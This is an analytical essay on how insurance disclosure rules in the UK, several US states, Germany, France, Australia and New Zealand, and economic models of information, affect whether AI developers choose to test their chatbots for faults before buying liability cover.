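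The insurer can reduce its payment even on claims unrelated to the evaluation, because the formula does not require the undisclosed fact to have caused the loss. If the same developer leaked its customers' data and faced a £4 million claim, the insurer would owe £2.5 million.

The size of the reduction depends on how much more the insurer would have charged, not on how dangerous the withheld fact was. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 4771444* found that Zurich had used an unfair method to reduce the claim of a business that had misstated its rebuilding costs, and pointed to the Act's method of comparing premiums. If an underwriter would have added only 10 percent to the premium for a fault that doubled the expected claims, withholding that fault would cost the developer about 9 percent of any claim.

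An insurer can both apply different terms and reduce the amount it pays. If it would have charged a premium of £320,000 and made the developer bear the first £1 million of any loss, it would owe 62.5 percent of the remaining £9 million, or £5.625 million.

The Commissions set limits on these reconstructions. The policyholder cannot argue that another insurer would have offered a better deal, or that it would have complied with a condition that the insurer never had the chance to impose. In their example, a business had not disclosed thefts of commercial vehicles in its area. When one of its own vehicles was stolen, it could not recover by arguing that it would have parked somewhere secure if the insurer had asked. Similarly, if an AI developer's insurer would have required it to end every chat after a hundred messages, the developer could not recover by arguing that it would have done so.

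Reducing a liability claim also creates practical problems for the insurer. The law firm Kennedys warns in *Proportionate reduction remedies in EL/PL claims* that proving the reduction can be expensive and may not be worthwhile on a small claim. Liability insurers usually control the defence of a lawsuit, and a developer that has to pay part of the damages itself may disagree with its insurer about whether to settle.

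### Five companies with the same fault

Imagine five developers whose chatbots all encourage self-harm in long conversations. The insurer charges each developer £200,000 if it does not know about the fault, and would charge £320,000 if it knew. During the year, the fault makes each developer liable for £10 million. Assume that the policy limit is high enough to cover this liability and that the insurer can prove its case whenever there is a breach.

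The table also covers two less favourable possibilities. In one, an insurer that knew about the fault would have kept the premium at £200,000 but excluded claims about self-harm. In the other, it would have declined to cover the company at all.

| What the company did | Insurer would have charged £320,000 | Insurer would have excluded self-harm | Insurer would have declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested and disclosed the result | Pays £320,000, recovers £10 million | Pays £200,000, recovers nothing for this loss | Has no policy with this insurer |
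| Tested and carelessly omitted the result | Pays £200,000, recovers £6.25 million | Pays £200,000, recovers nothing for this loss | Gets its £200,000 back, recovers nothing |
| Tested and deliberately hid the result | Loses its £200,000, recovers nothing | Loses its £200,000, recovers nothing | Loses its £200,000, recovers nothing |
| Never tested and suspected nothing | Pays £200,000, recovers £10 million | Pays £200,000, recovers £10 million | Pays £200,000, recovers £10 million |
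| Suspected the fault and refused to check | Treated as knowing: recovers £6.25 million or nothing | Treated as knowing: recovers nothing for this loss | Treated as knowing: recovers nothing |

The outcome for the company that refused to check is uncertain. If its senior managers suspected the fault, the company has blind-eye knowledge of it and should have disclosed it. But the rule on blind-eye knowledge applies only to sections 3 to 5, which define the duty, and not to section 8, which determines whether a breach was deliberate or reckless. The insurer would still have to prove that the company knew it was in breach or did not care. The insurer might well prove this if managers avoided a test because they feared the result, but if those managers honestly thought that insurers did not want to hear about an unconfirmed worry, the company could still recover £6.25 million.

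When disclosure only raises the premium, the law makes hiding a bad test result much more costly than having one, so a developer that has one would be foolish to hide it. The company that tested and disclosed pays an extra £120,000 and has full cover, while the company that hid the same result loses £10 million of cover.

A developer that has not yet run the test pays £120,000 less if it never tests than if it tests and discloses, and it recovers the full £10 million either way. The higher premium is not a penalty, since it is the price of a risk that the insurer now understands, but it still gives the developer a financial reason not to test.

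The difference is far larger if the insurer would have excluded the behaviour or declined the risk. The company that tested and told the truth then has no cover for the £10 million loss, while the company that suspected nothing is fully covered. Proportionate reduction does not help the careless company, because there is no higher premium to compare with the one it paid. It also recovers nothing, so disclosure would not have improved its position with this insurer. But the company that disclosed learns that it has no cover before anyone sues, so it can repair the fault or look for another insurer.

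A company that avoids a test it expects to fail cannot benefit from the "suspected nothing" row. Its managers suspected a problem, so the last row applies.

### How much proportionate remedies change

The reform had few critics, but some of them told the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission that proportionate remedies would weaken the incentive to disclose. The Commissions replied that the insurer would still receive adequate compensation, so policyholders would still have a strong interest in making a fair presentation.

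The arithmetic gives the critics some support. Suppose the chance of the £10 million loss is 3.2 percent a year, so that £320,000 is the expected cost of claims. The careless company saves £120,000 in premium but would bear £3.75 million of the loss, which is also an expected cost of £120,000. On average it is no worse off than if it had disclosed, because it has in effect bought 62.5 percent of the cover at the proper price.

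That calculation assumes that the insurer always discovers the omission and proves its case. If the insurer succeeds only half the time, the omission saves £120,000 and costs an average of £60,000.

A small company that could not survive a £3.75 million bill would still be unwise to take the chance, since it presumably bought insurance to avoid such bills. A large developer might care less. But neither can safely plan an omission, because that would be deliberate and the company would lose the whole policy. The weaker incentive is more likely to affect how much effort a company puts into getting test results to whoever fills in the insurance form.

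The reform also made testing less risky. Under the 1906 Act, the careless company would have recovered nothing on its claim and got its £200,000 premium back. A developer that runs hundreds of evaluations will probably forget to pass one on eventually, and under the old law each additional report was another whose omission could void the whole policy. Now an honest omission may cost the developer only part of a claim, if the insurer would have covered the risk at a higher price. The £120,000 difference between testing with full disclosure and never testing is the same under both Acts, because neither company has breached its duty.

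Businesses and insurers can agree on other remedies. Airmic has published a sample clause that lets the policyholder pay the missing premium instead of taking a reduced claim. Under that clause, the careless company would pay another £120,000 and recover the full £10 million. The Commissions had declined to make this the general rule, because it would force the insurer to cover a risk after it had materialised. The insurer would also collect the missing premium only from companies that made a claim, so companies that never claimed would pay nothing for an omission.

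An insurer can instead include a term that restores its right to avoid the policy for every breach, however innocent. The Act allows this if the term is clear and the insurer takes sufficient steps to draw it to the policyholder's attention beforehand. An AI insurer might use such a term to encourage full disclosure, but a developer could then once again lose its entire policy over one forgotten report.

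## Do other countries' disclosure rules favour ignorance?

Insurance laws outside the UK differ on three points that matter to a company deciding whether to test its product. Some require a business to volunteer material facts, while others only require truthful answers to the insurer's questions. Most cover only what the business actually knows, whereas the UK's duty of fair presentation also covers what a reasonable search would have found. The laws also differ on whether a business can lose its whole policy over an honest mistake.

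### California and New York

In the United States, the answer depends on the state. In California, section 332 of the Insurance Code requires each party to volunteer "all facts within his knowledge" that are material, or that he believes to be material, if the other side has no means of finding them out (Justia, *Article 1. Concealment*, 2010). Failing to do so is concealment, and section 331 allows the other party to rescind (the American term for avoid) the insurance whether the concealment was "intentional or unintentional". The legislature enacted that rule in 1935, and Counsel Stack's *California Statutes § 331* still lists it. Sections 358 and 359 give the same remedy for a statement that does not match the facts.

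*Rescission of Insurance Policies* traces the code to the marine rule that Lord Mansfield explained in *Carter v Boehm*. It also warns that an insurer that rescinds without enough evidence may be sued for more than the policy was worth.

This combination disadvantages a developer that investigates. The developer need not disclose a fault that nobody has found, but each extra report is one more that it could innocently omit, and, as under the UK's 1906 Act, that omission could void the policy.

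New York's main provision, section 3105 of its Insurance Law, covers only what the applicant tells the insurer. *Representations by the insured* (New York State Senate, 2014) defines a representation as a statement "as to past or present fact" that induces the insurer to make the contract. A developer that says nothing about long conversations has made no representation about them, although deliberate concealment may still be fraud under other rules. A forecast that the next model will be safe is not a representation either.

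A false statement defeats the policy only if it was material, which in New York means that the insurer would have refused to make "such contract" if it had known the truth. The insurer's record of accepting or rejecting similar risks is admissible as evidence. Section 3105 does not provide for a proportionate reduction of the claim, so an insurer that would only have charged more must argue that it would have refused this contract at this price. If it succeeds, the policyholder loses all cover under the policy.

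The section requires intent only for policies that cover medical expenses, which implies that an innocent false statement can void other kinds of policy. States differ on this. Washington's insurance code requires an intent to deceive. In Illinois, an insurer can void a policy if a false statement was intended to deceive or materially affected its decision to take the risk. A manufacturer there lost its cyber insurance after giving one wrong answer.

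### Travelers v International Control Services

International Control Services (ICS), based in Decatur, Illinois, makes electronics for other companies. In December 2020 hackers used an administrator's username and password to launch a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. When ICS applied to the insurer Travelers for cyber cover in 2022, it disclosed this attack and said it had since improved its security, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022).

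The application also asked about multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code sent to a phone. The law firm Taft quotes the question in *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims*: "Indicate whether the Applicant requires multi-factor authentication for administrative or privileged access?" ICS answered yes. Its president and someone responsible for its network security signed the application.

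Travelers issued a policy, worth $1 million according to Reed Smith (2022), that began on 4 April. In May ransomware struck ICS again. Travelers investigated and concluded that ICS had used multi-factor authentication to protect only its firewall, the barrier between its network and the internet. On 6 July Travelers asked a federal court to rescind the policy, saying it would never have issued the policy had it known this. Taft thought Travelers might have difficulty winning this argument. The question had not mentioned servers.

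The court never had to decide, because on 26 August the two companies jointly asked it to declare the policy "null and void, from its inception" (Insurance Journal, 2022). ICS gave up cover for all past, present and future claims, and each side paid its own legal costs. Reporters could not reach ICS for comment, so its reasons for settling are unknown.

Travelers insured ICS despite the bad news it had disclosed, and ICS lost the policy because of its reassuring answer. An AI developer could make the same mistake if an insurer asked whether it tests its models for harmful behaviour and it said yes after testing them only in short conversations. Under the Illinois rule, it would not matter whether the people who signed the form believed the answer.

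### Germany and France: the insurer has to ask

Germany abolished the general duty to volunteer facts in 2008. Under section 19 of its Insurance Contract Act, a policyholder has to disclose material circumstances only if the insurer has asked about them in "text form", such as on paper or by email. Questions that an agent shows the customer on a laptop, without leaving a copy, do not count. The same rule applies at renewal, so barring fraud, a German developer does not have to disclose anything if its insurer renews without asking questions.

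The German duty covers only what the policyholder knows, even if it was grossly negligent in not learning more. A company has to try to recall what it once knew, which can include looking it up, but it does not have to discover anything new.

The remedy depends on how badly the policyholder behaved and on what the insurer would have done:

- If the policyholder intentionally gave a wrong answer, the insurer can avoid the contract.
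- If it was grossly negligent, the insurer can avoid the contract only if it would have refused the risk on any terms.
- If it was slightly careless or blameless, the insurer cannot avoid the contract. It can end the cover for the future if it would have refused the risk.

The policyholder has to prove that it was no more than slightly careless. If the insurer would have accepted the risk on different terms, it can add those terms afterwards. The German financial regulator BaFin describes this adjustment in its guidance on health insurance. A company that should have paid more then owes the extra premium but keeps its full claim, much as under Airmic's sample clause in the UK. An added exclusion is more dangerous, because it can apply from the start of the contract and remove all cover for the loss. Some German scholars argue that an insurer should not be able to backdate an exclusion over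 a minor slip.

Insurers generally cannot contract out of these rules to the policyholder's disadvantage, except when covering large commercial risks. An insurer could therefore write a duty to volunteer facts into a big AI developer's policy, although a court reviewing standard terms would still use section 19 as a benchmark.

France also relies on questions. Its Insurance Code obliges the insured "to answer accurately the questions asked by the insurer" (*Article L113-2 of the French Insurance Code*, translated by French Business Law). The questions have to be reasonably precise. *La fausse déclaration intentionnelle du risque* (Mespoulet-Beauves, Gamet and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French insurance ombudsman, explains that an insurer that asks in general terms cannot complain about an imprecise answer. An underwriter who asked a developer whether its AI was "safe" would learn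 little and have little to rely on later.

Under article L113-8, the contract is void if the insured deliberately lied or withheld something that led the insurer to misjudge the risk, even if the hidden fact had nothing to do with the loss. The insurer keeps the premiums already paid and can claim any still due. But French law presumes good faith, so the insurer has to prove bad faith. If it cannot, article L113-9 reduces the claim by the same ratio as proportionate reduction in the UK. An insurer that discovers the error before any loss can propose a higher premium or cancel the policy with ten days' notice.

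Article L113-9 has no separate rule for an insurer that would have excluded the danger or refused the risk, so a French developer that carelessly omitted a bad test result would seem to recover part of its claim in cases where a British one would recover nothing. Mespoulet-Beauves and colleagues point out that the parties cannot agree on a harsher or gentler penalty. A French insurer therefore could not restore the right to avoid the policy for innocent mistakes, as a British one can.

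Both countries also require some disclosure during the policy. In France, the insured has 15 days to report new circumstances that increase the risk or create new risks, if they make its earlier answers inaccurate. In Germany, a policyholder that has unknowingly increased the risk must report this promptly once it realises it has done so. AI developers often update their models, and an update could weaken a safeguard without anyone noticing. Both duties begin when the company becomes aware of the change, so a developer that does not retest after each update may delay its duty to report.

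These duties could also discourage developers from postponing a test until after renewal, since a French developer might have to report a bad result within 15 days. The duty covers new circumstances, such as a fault introduced by a recent update, but arguably not a fault that was there all along.

### Australia and New Zealand

Australian businesses must volunteer relevant facts to their insurers, but only facts they know. Section 21 of the *Insurance Contracts Act 1984*, in the compilation published by the Australian Government (2021), covers every matter "known to the insured" that the insured knows to be relevant to the insurer's decision, or that a reasonable person could be expected to know is relevant. The reasonable-person test applies to whether a known fact is relevant, not to what the company should have discovered. A developer that measured a 6 percent failure rate would therefore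 struggle to argue that it thought the rate was irrelevant to the insurer, whereas a developer that never measured the rate does not have that fact to disclose.

According to an article on life insurance published by Mondaq, "knows" in section 21 means actual knowledge, and even a strong suspicion is not enough. A chief executive who strongly suspects a fault and puts off testing for it would have blind-eye knowledge of it in the UK, but on this reading would not know of it in Australia. However, he does know that he suspects a fault, and a reasonable person might realise that an insurer would want to hear about the suspicion.

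The Act also requires an insurer to explain the duty in writing before the contract begins. An insurer that fails to do so loses its remedy for any breach that was not fraudulent. If the applicant leaves a question blank or gives an obviously incomplete answer, the insurer waives disclosure on that subject. An untrue statement is not a misrepresentation if the applicant believed it and a reasonable person would have believed it too.

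Under section 28, the insurer can avoid the policy only for fraud. Even then, a court can order it to pay some or all of a claim if avoidance would be harsh and the fraud did the insurer little or no harm. For any other breach, the insurer's liability falls to what it would have been had the company disclosed properly. This protects honest companies less than it appears to, because liability can fall to zero. TurksLegal's *When reliance on non-disclosure can be a breach of utmost good faith* (2021) notes that this happens when the insurer shows that it would not have provided cover at all.

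New Zealand is moving to the British model. Its *Contracts of Insurance Act 2024* takes effect on 15 November 2027, according to *Insurance contract law review*, a page from the country's business ministry, MBIE. Until then, businesses must still disclose all material information under the older duty. Kennedys' *New Zealand's new Contracts of Insurance Act 2024* describes the new disclosure rules as largely a copy of the UK's. They include the reasonable search, according to a summary by the insurer Vero, and proportionate remedies, according to the New Zealand Government.

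### One missing test, six sets of rules

Suppose a developer does not test its chatbot in very long conversations, although all its competitors test theirs. Its managers know they have skipped the test, but nobody suspects a fault. The insurer's form does not mention the subject, and neither does the developer. While the policy is in force, the chatbot's safeguards fail in a long conversation, and a user's family sues.

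| Law | Must a business volunteer facts? | Does the duty go beyond what it knows? | Can an honest mistake void the policy? | What happens to the silent developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, and New Zealand from November 2027 | Yes | Yes, to what a reasonable search would find | Only if the insurer would have refused the risk | Probably in breach; may lose some or all of the claim |
| Australia | Yes | No, but a reasonable person judges what is relevant | No, but the claim can fall to zero | Probably in breach; may lose some or all of the claim |
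| California | Yes | No | Yes | Arguably in breach; may lose the whole policy |
| New York | No, under section 3105 | No | Yes, if a false statement was material | Keeps its cover |
| Germany | No | No | Not if the company was at most slightly careless | Keeps its cover |
| France | No | No | No | Keeps its cover |

The last column applies the statutes to a situation their drafters did not have in mind. In the UK, Australia and California, the result depends on whether a court considers the missing test important enough to disclose. A court is most likely to do so if every competitor runs the test. Even a duty to disclose only known facts can cover the missing test, because the developer's managers know they skipped it.

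### When ignorance has an advantage

The law in Germany, France and New York is more lenient towards a developer that stays silent, but this does not necessarily give developers a reason to stay ignorant. In the earlier UK example, finding and disclosing a fault raised the premium from £200,000 to £320,000. Under German law, if the insurer asked nothing, a developer that had found the fault could usually stay silent and pay the lower premium, although a court might treat silence about a grave and obvious danger as fraud. A developer that had never tested would pay the same premium, and both would have full cover, so testing would not make insurance more expensive. The insurer would be worse off because it would be exposed to adverse selection.

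Not testing becomes an advantage again once the insurer asks about results. If the form asks whether any evaluation has found that the model encourages self-harm, a developer whose tests found this has to say yes and may pay more, while one that never tested can truthfully say no. A question that begins "Are you aware of any" has the same weakness. In all six rows of the table, such questions favour companies that have not looked for problems.

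California's rules favour ignorance most. A company must volunteer what it knows and can lose the whole policy over an innocent omission, but the code does not hold it responsible for what it could have found out. Australia also limits the duty to what the company knows, though its remedy is milder. The UK rules do the most to remove the advantage of ignorance, because they also cover unread reports and suspicions that managers refused to check.

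### Asking whether the company has tested

An insurer in any of these countries can deal with a developer's silence by asking about testing, for example "Have you tested this model in conversations of more than a hundred messages?" A developer can answer this accurately however little it knows about the model's behaviour. The question triggers the duty to answer in Germany (if it is in text form) and in France. In New York the answer is a statement of past or present fact. In California, section 333 excuses a party from volunteering certain matters "except in answer to the inquiries of the other", and the UK's exceptions likewise do not apply when the insurer asks.

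A developer that falsely answered yes would be in the same position as ICS, and its loss would depend on where it was insured. Suppose it had answered carelessly and the insurer would have refused the risk if given the correct answer. A British insurer could avoid the policy but would have to return the premium. An Australian insurer could reduce the claim to zero, unless the developer had reasonably believed its answer. A French insurer that could not prove bad faith would probably have to pay part of the claim. In Germany the developer would keep its claim only if it could prove that it had been no more than slightly careless.

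The insurer also has to insist on an answer. In Australia, the insurer waives any question the applicant leaves blank. German courts expect an insurer to follow up on missing or plainly inconsistent answers before it can rely on them, unless the policyholder acted fraudulently.

If an insurer asks whether a developer has tested its model in long conversations, and the developer truthfully answers no, the developer has met its legal duty on that question. The insurer can then charge more, exclude claims from long conversations or make the test a condition of cover. If the insurer does none of these, the developer still saves money by not testing.

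## When does testing pay under a duty to disclose?

Whether a developer saves money by not testing depends on what it could do with the result. Economists define the private value of information as the difference between how well off someone can expect to be with it and without it. Its social value also includes everyone else's gains and losses. An evaluation that would spare users serious harm has a high social value, but its private value to the developer may be zero or negative.

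Information does not usually hurt the person who gets it, because they can ignore it and do what they would have done anyway. But it can hurt someone buying insurance, because the insurer may learn the same thing and change the price.

Suppose a developer might have to pay £100 million in damages next year. The chance of this is 10 percent if its model is dangerous and 2 percent if it is not, and without an evaluation the two cases are equally likely. The overall chance is then 6 percent, so the fair premium (one that equals the expected claims) is £6 million. An evaluation would show which kind of model the developer has. If the developer must disclose the result, the premium becomes either £10 million or £2 million.

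An evaluation changes what people know about the model, not how dangerous it is, so the two possible premiums of £10 million and £2 million still average £6 million. Unless somebody then repairs the model, the developer has only exchanged a certain £6 million premium for an even chance of either one, which is the classification risk.

A large company may not mind the gamble, but the owner of a small one might. Say she has £11 million, and each pound matters more to her the fewer she has left. A common way to represent this is to value money by its square root. A premium of £10 million would leave her with £1 million, and one of £2 million would leave her with £9 million. The square roots are 1 and 3, which average 2, the value of having £4 million for certain. The gamble is therefore as bad for her as a certain premium of £7 million, which is £1 million more than she would pay if she never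 tested.

### A model with a costly test

The most useful model of this choice comes from research on genetic tests and health insurance. *How is the Trade-off between Adverse Selection and Discrimination Risk Affected* (Bardey, De Donder and Mantilla, 2017) models a population in which some people have a high risk of an illness and the rest have a low risk. People can learn their own type only by taking a test, which is always right. K stands for the test's fee plus the distress of knowing the result.

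People can also take a precaution at cost c. It makes high-risk people less likely to fall ill and does nothing for low-risk people, but c is low enough that anyone who does not know their type will take it. The practical benefit of the test is that people who learn they are low-risk can stop taking the precaution.

Insurers compete, so they offer full cover at fair premiums. The fair premium is H for high-risk people and L for low-risk people. If a share λ of the population is high-risk, the fair premium for an untested person is the average, A = λH + (1 − λ)L.

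Under compulsory disclosure, anyone who takes the test must show the insurer the result. A person with income y who does not test is left with y − A − c for certain. A person who tests is left with y − H − c − K after a bad result and y − L − K after a good one. If v measures how much they value the money they have left, they will test only if:

**λ × v(y − H − c − K) + (1 − λ) × v(y − L − K) > v(y − A − c)**

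For someone who cares only about the average outcome, the premiums cancel out, because the average of H and L is A. That leaves a simpler formula:

**average gain from testing = (chance of a good result × cost of the precaution) − cost of the test**

Someone who dislikes risk needs an average gain large enough to make up for the gamble between H and L.

Under voluntary disclosure, people with good results show them and pay L, while people with bad results claim never to have tested. The insurer cannot tell them from people who really haven't tested, so it must charge everyone who claims ignorance the same premium, set high enough to cover the hidden bad risks. Someone who gets a bad result therefore loses only the price of the test, because they pay the same premium as if they had never taken it.

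Suppose 50 out of 100 developers test their models, and 25 of those get bad results and say nothing. That leaves the insurer with 75 silent developers, 50 of them untested. Its fair premium for all 75 is two-thirds of the £6 million for an untested developer plus one-third of the £10 million for one with bad results, or about £7.3 million. The untested developers pay £1.3 million extra because of the 25 hiding bad results, which gives them another reason to test.

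Testing is therefore always more attractive under voluntary than under compulsory disclosure. The UK's duty of fair presentation resembles the compulsory rule, while German law resembles the voluntary one when the insurer does not ask about test results.

### The envelopes in Toulouse

Bardey and colleagues tried out their model on 67 master's students at the Toulouse School of Economics in December 2015 and February 2016. Each student received a sealed envelope. Half the envelopes contained a green card, which stood for low risk, and half contained a red card, which stood for high risk. The instructions did not mention illness or insurance.

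The students then made 20 choices between opening the envelope and leaving it closed for a guaranteed sum of money. The choices combined four test costs, from €2 to €8, with five assumptions about how many people were hiding bad results. The researchers paid each student according to one of these choices, an average of €23.

Students started each task with €36. When disclosure was compulsory and the test cost €2, a student who left the envelope closed would keep €24. A student who opened it would keep €31.20 if the card was green and €16.40 if it was red. When disclosure was voluntary, a student with a red card could hide it and keep €22, provided nobody else hid a bad result.

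Under compulsory disclosure, only 7.5 percent of the students (five people) chose to test at the lowest cost, and nobody did at the two highest costs. Under voluntary disclosure, nearly everyone tested at the lowest cost, and fewer did as the cost rose. More students tested when more people were hiding bad results, because staying untested had become more expensive.

In Bardey and colleagues' experiment, testing under compulsory disclosure lost money on average even at the lowest cost. The average of €31.20 and €16.40 is €23.80, which is less than the €24 available for certain. (By the formula, the gain is half of the €3.60 precaution, minus the €2 cost of the test, or −€0.20.) Even a student who did not mind risk would have left the envelope closed, so the figures do not quite support the paper's conclusion that people are "extremely sensitive" to the risk of a bad classification. A test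 costing €1 would have measured the students' dislike of risk better, because taking it would have gained them 80 cents on average.

The experiment shows that the disclosure rule can greatly affect how many people choose to test. With the same test at the same price, almost everyone chose to take it under one rule and almost no one did under the other.

It is hard to say how far this applies to companies. Bardey, De Donder and Mantilla (2019) warn in the revised version of the paper that real decisions are more complicated and have higher stakes. Investors who own shares in many companies have little reason to worry about a single premium, so they should mind the gamble less than a student would, but a manager who has to explain a £4 million overspend might mind it more.

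Good news was useful to students in Toulouse because it meant they could skip the precaution, but an AI developer usually gains more from bad news, which shows its engineers what to repair. Also, in the model, insurers always offer cover at a fair price, whereas a real insurer may refuse.

### What if the insurer knows that a test took place?

*Adverse selection with endogenous information in insurance markets* (Doherty and Thistle, 1996) showed that a company cannot avoid the problem just by keeping its results confidential if the insurer can see that it has tested. In the paper's model, the private value of information can be negative unless customers can also hide that they have it.

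Barigozzi and Henriet (2008), in *Genetic Information*, explain that if insurers can see who has taken a test, letting people withhold the result leads to the same outcome as a duty to disclose it. Insurers can offer the average premium to people who have not tested. They charge the high premium to anyone who has tested but will not show the result, because that person must have had a bad one. A law that protected the contents of an evaluation but let the insurer ask whether it had taken place would therefore give a developer no more reason to test than a duty to disclose would.

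People can take a genetic test in secret fairly easily. Bardey and De Donder (2024), in *A Welfare Analysis of Genetic Testing in Health Insurance Markets*, doubt that a duty to disclose genetic tests can be enforced, because people can post a sample to a laboratory abroad and read the result online. A formal AI evaluation is harder to hide. It may occupy a team for weeks and leave behind plans, transcripts and invoices, which an insurer disputing a large claim will probably look for. The compulsory disclosure model therefore fits formal evaluations better than the genetic tests for which economists designed it. Informal testing, such as an engineer trying thirty conversations and mentioning them over lunch, is more like the postal test because it is easier to hide.

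Secrecy has a clearer benefit when people can act on what they learn. In *On the Value of a Checkup* (1998), Doherty and Posey add the option of treatment to a similar model. They find that people have reason to test if they can keep both the test and its result from the insurer, because those who get a bad result can be treated.

### When silence looks bad

People cannot always hide bad results, even when disclosure is voluntary. Suppose five developers have tested their models and have expected claims of £2 million, £4 million, £6 million, £8 million and £10 million. They may stay silent but cannot lie, because a false statement would put their cover at risk. If all five stay silent, the insurer charges each the average, £6 million.

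The two safest developers can get a lower price by disclosing, so they do. The other three cost the insurer £8 million on average, so the £6 million developer discloses as well. The remaining two average £9 million, which gives the £8 million developer reason to disclose too. Only the most dangerous developer has not disclosed, and the insurer can work out why. Economists call this unravelling.

In *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985), Matthews and Postlewaite extended the argument to sellers who have not yet tested their products. Wilson's *Acquisition and disclosure of genetic information under alternative policy regimes* (2005) applies their model to insurance, with the applicant as the seller and the insurer as the buyer.

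In the model, the applicant can test secretly and at no cost. If no rule requires disclosure, an applicant who claims not to know their risk might be hiding a bad result, so the insurer assumes the worst. The applicant therefore does best to take the test and disclose the result, even a bad one, because silence would cost just as much.

A disclosure rule removes this pressure. If the law reliably punishes people who conceal results, the insurer can believe an applicant who claims not to have tested, and charges them the average premium. The applicant then tests only if they would rather the insurer knew the result. Matthews and Postlewaite observed that any change a disclosure rule makes will be "just the opposite of its intent".

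This suggests that the duty of fair presentation could reduce testing by making a developer's claim of ignorance more believable, as well as by making bad results expensive.

How much this matters for AI depends on whether insurers would otherwise have treated silence as bad news. Wilson lists three situations in which a claim of ignorance is believable even without a disclosure rule: when the insurer can see whether a test took place, when testing or disclosure is costly, and when a test may reveal nothing. She thinks the last does not apply to genetic tests, which show clearly whether someone has a particular gene. It does apply to AI evaluations, where testers who find two alarming conversations out of 200 may disagree about what they have found. Many evaluations are also expensive, and a developer could run any number of them, so not having a particular result is not suspicious in itself.

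Unravelling also requires insurers to be sceptical, which they aren't always. The Law Commissions heard of cases in which the worst presentation of a risk got the lowest quote. If an insurer rewards vagueness, a developer has no reason to test in order to show that its risks are low. Unravelling is most likely when an evaluation is cheap, gives a clear answer and is already standard among the developer's competitors, because an insurer could then reasonably wonder why this developer had no result.

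### Why some economists still rank a duty to disclose first

Peter, Richter and Thistle (2017), in *Endogenous information, adverse selection, and prevention*, compare four policies on genetic information. They nonetheless rank a duty to disclose first, and they rank a ban on insurers' use of the information last. This is a Pareto ranking, which means that moving to a higher-ranked policy makes nobody worse off.

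Barigozzi and Henriet reach the same ranking in a similar model. They compare these policies:

- Insurers may demand tests.
- Customers must disclose the results of any tests they have chosen to take.
- Customers may disclose their results if they wish.
- Insurers may not use test results at all.

In their model, the test is free and everyone starts out identical. Under voluntary disclosure, everyone takes the test because a good result earns a discount and they can withhold a bad one. But the insurer knows that everyone has tested, so it infers that anyone who doesn't disclose a result got a bad one and charges them the high premium. Everyone therefore faces a gamble between the high and low premiums, even if they can do nothing useful with the result.

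Under a duty to disclose, people can stay untested and pay the average premium. They test only if the practical benefit of knowing outweighs the classification risk, which is the chance that a bad result raises their premium. When they do test, the outcome is the same as under voluntary disclosure. Otherwise, they avoid a gamble on their premium that would not have benefited them. A ban on insurers using test results ranks last because insurers can then separate good risks from bad only by offering different levels of cover, so low-risk people have to accept partial cover to get a low premium.

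The practical benefit of testing depends on the cost of the precaution. In *Genetic Testing with Primary Prevention and Moral Hazard*, an earlier paper on compulsory disclosure, Bardey and De Donder find that when insurers can see whether people take the precaution, people test only if it is neither very cheap nor very expensive. The test result would not change what people do at either extreme, because they will take a very cheap precaution without knowing their type and won't take a very expensive one whatever the test shows.

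The papers seem to disagree for two main reasons. The first is that they make different assumptions about the test. According to Bardey and colleagues, a duty to disclose ranks first in the other models because those models assume that tests are free and equally unpleasant for everyone. Under voluntary disclosure, people who find testing too expensive or too upsetting stay untested, and people with bad results can pass as untested too. If the test is so cheap that everyone takes it, people with bad results can no longer do this, and the models agree.

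The other reason is that the papers measure success differently. Bardey and colleagues argue that a government that wants more people to test should prefer voluntary disclosure, though their 2017 version predicts that fewer than half of policyholders would prefer it once premiums had risen to cover the hidden bad results. Peter and colleagues, like Barigozzi and Henriet, ask which policy is best for policyholders. Bardey and De Donder give a numerical example in which more testing lowers policyholders' total welfare, because the hidden bad results make cover more expensive for everyone else.

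Cheaper testing does not necessarily make customers or insurers better off. *Facilitating Consumer Learning in Insurance Markets* (Lagerlöf and Schottmüller, 2013) studies a market with a single insurer and customers who can test in secret. If testing becomes just cheap enough that customers start to test, both they and the insurer can be worse off. Customers now pay for the tests, and the insurer may offer them less suitable policies. However, customers in this model cannot use the results to prevent losses.

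All these rankings leave out the people who matter most in the AI case, the users a product might harm. Someone who does not take a genetic test mainly puts their own health at risk, so it makes sense to let them weigh the benefits of knowing against the risk of a higher premium. A developer that does not test its chatbot puts its users at risk, and their injuries affect its decision only through the damages it might have to pay, most of which the insurer covers. A duty to disclose may therefore be a poor rule for the public even if it is the best one for policyholders.

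### Will the insurer give credit for a repair?

So far the developer facing a £100 million loss has been unable to do anything about a bad result. Now suppose its engineers can spend £1 million repairing a dangerous model, cutting the chance of the loss from 10 percent to 3 percent. The repair reduces expected claims by £7 million, so it is worth making.

The developer is fully insured and must disclose its evaluation results. The next table shows its total spending on insurance and repairs, excluding the cost of the evaluation.

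| What happens | If the model is dangerous | If it is not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer does not test | £6 million | £6 million | £6 million |
| It tests, and the insurer credits the repair | £4 million (£3 million premium and £1 million repair) | £2 million | £3 million |
| It tests, and the insurer ignores the repair | £10 million, with no repair | £2 million | £6 million |

If the insurer prices the model as repaired, testing halves the developer's expected cost. It also removes most of the gamble, because the bill is either £4 million or £2 million. For the owner with £11 million, that is only slightly worse than paying £3 million for certain.

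If the insurer ignores the repair, testing gains the developer nothing on average and adds risk. The developer also has no financial reason to make the repair, because it would spend £1 million and the insurer would keep the £7 million saving. A conscientious developer would probably repair the model anyway. It would then pay £11 million after a bad result and £2 million after a good one. The average is £6.5 million, which is £500,000 more than a developer that never tested would pay.

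Steven Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), which deals with sales in general, distinguishes two kinds of information. One kind makes the thing for sale more valuable because somebody can act on it, and the other only affects its price. A seller who has to disclose what they learn still has reason to look for the first kind, because buyers will pay more for the improved product. An AI developer has the same incentive only if fixing the problems it finds lowers its premium.

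In a competitive market, the premium should fall once the developer repairs the fault, because a rival insurer could profitably cover the repaired model for much less than £10 million. But the rival would need to believe the repair worked. The only evidence may be an assurance from the developer's own engineers or a second evaluation they ran, and the developer may have just a few weeks before renewal to persuade an underwriter who has never priced this fault. A bad result may also make the underwriter suspect other faults.

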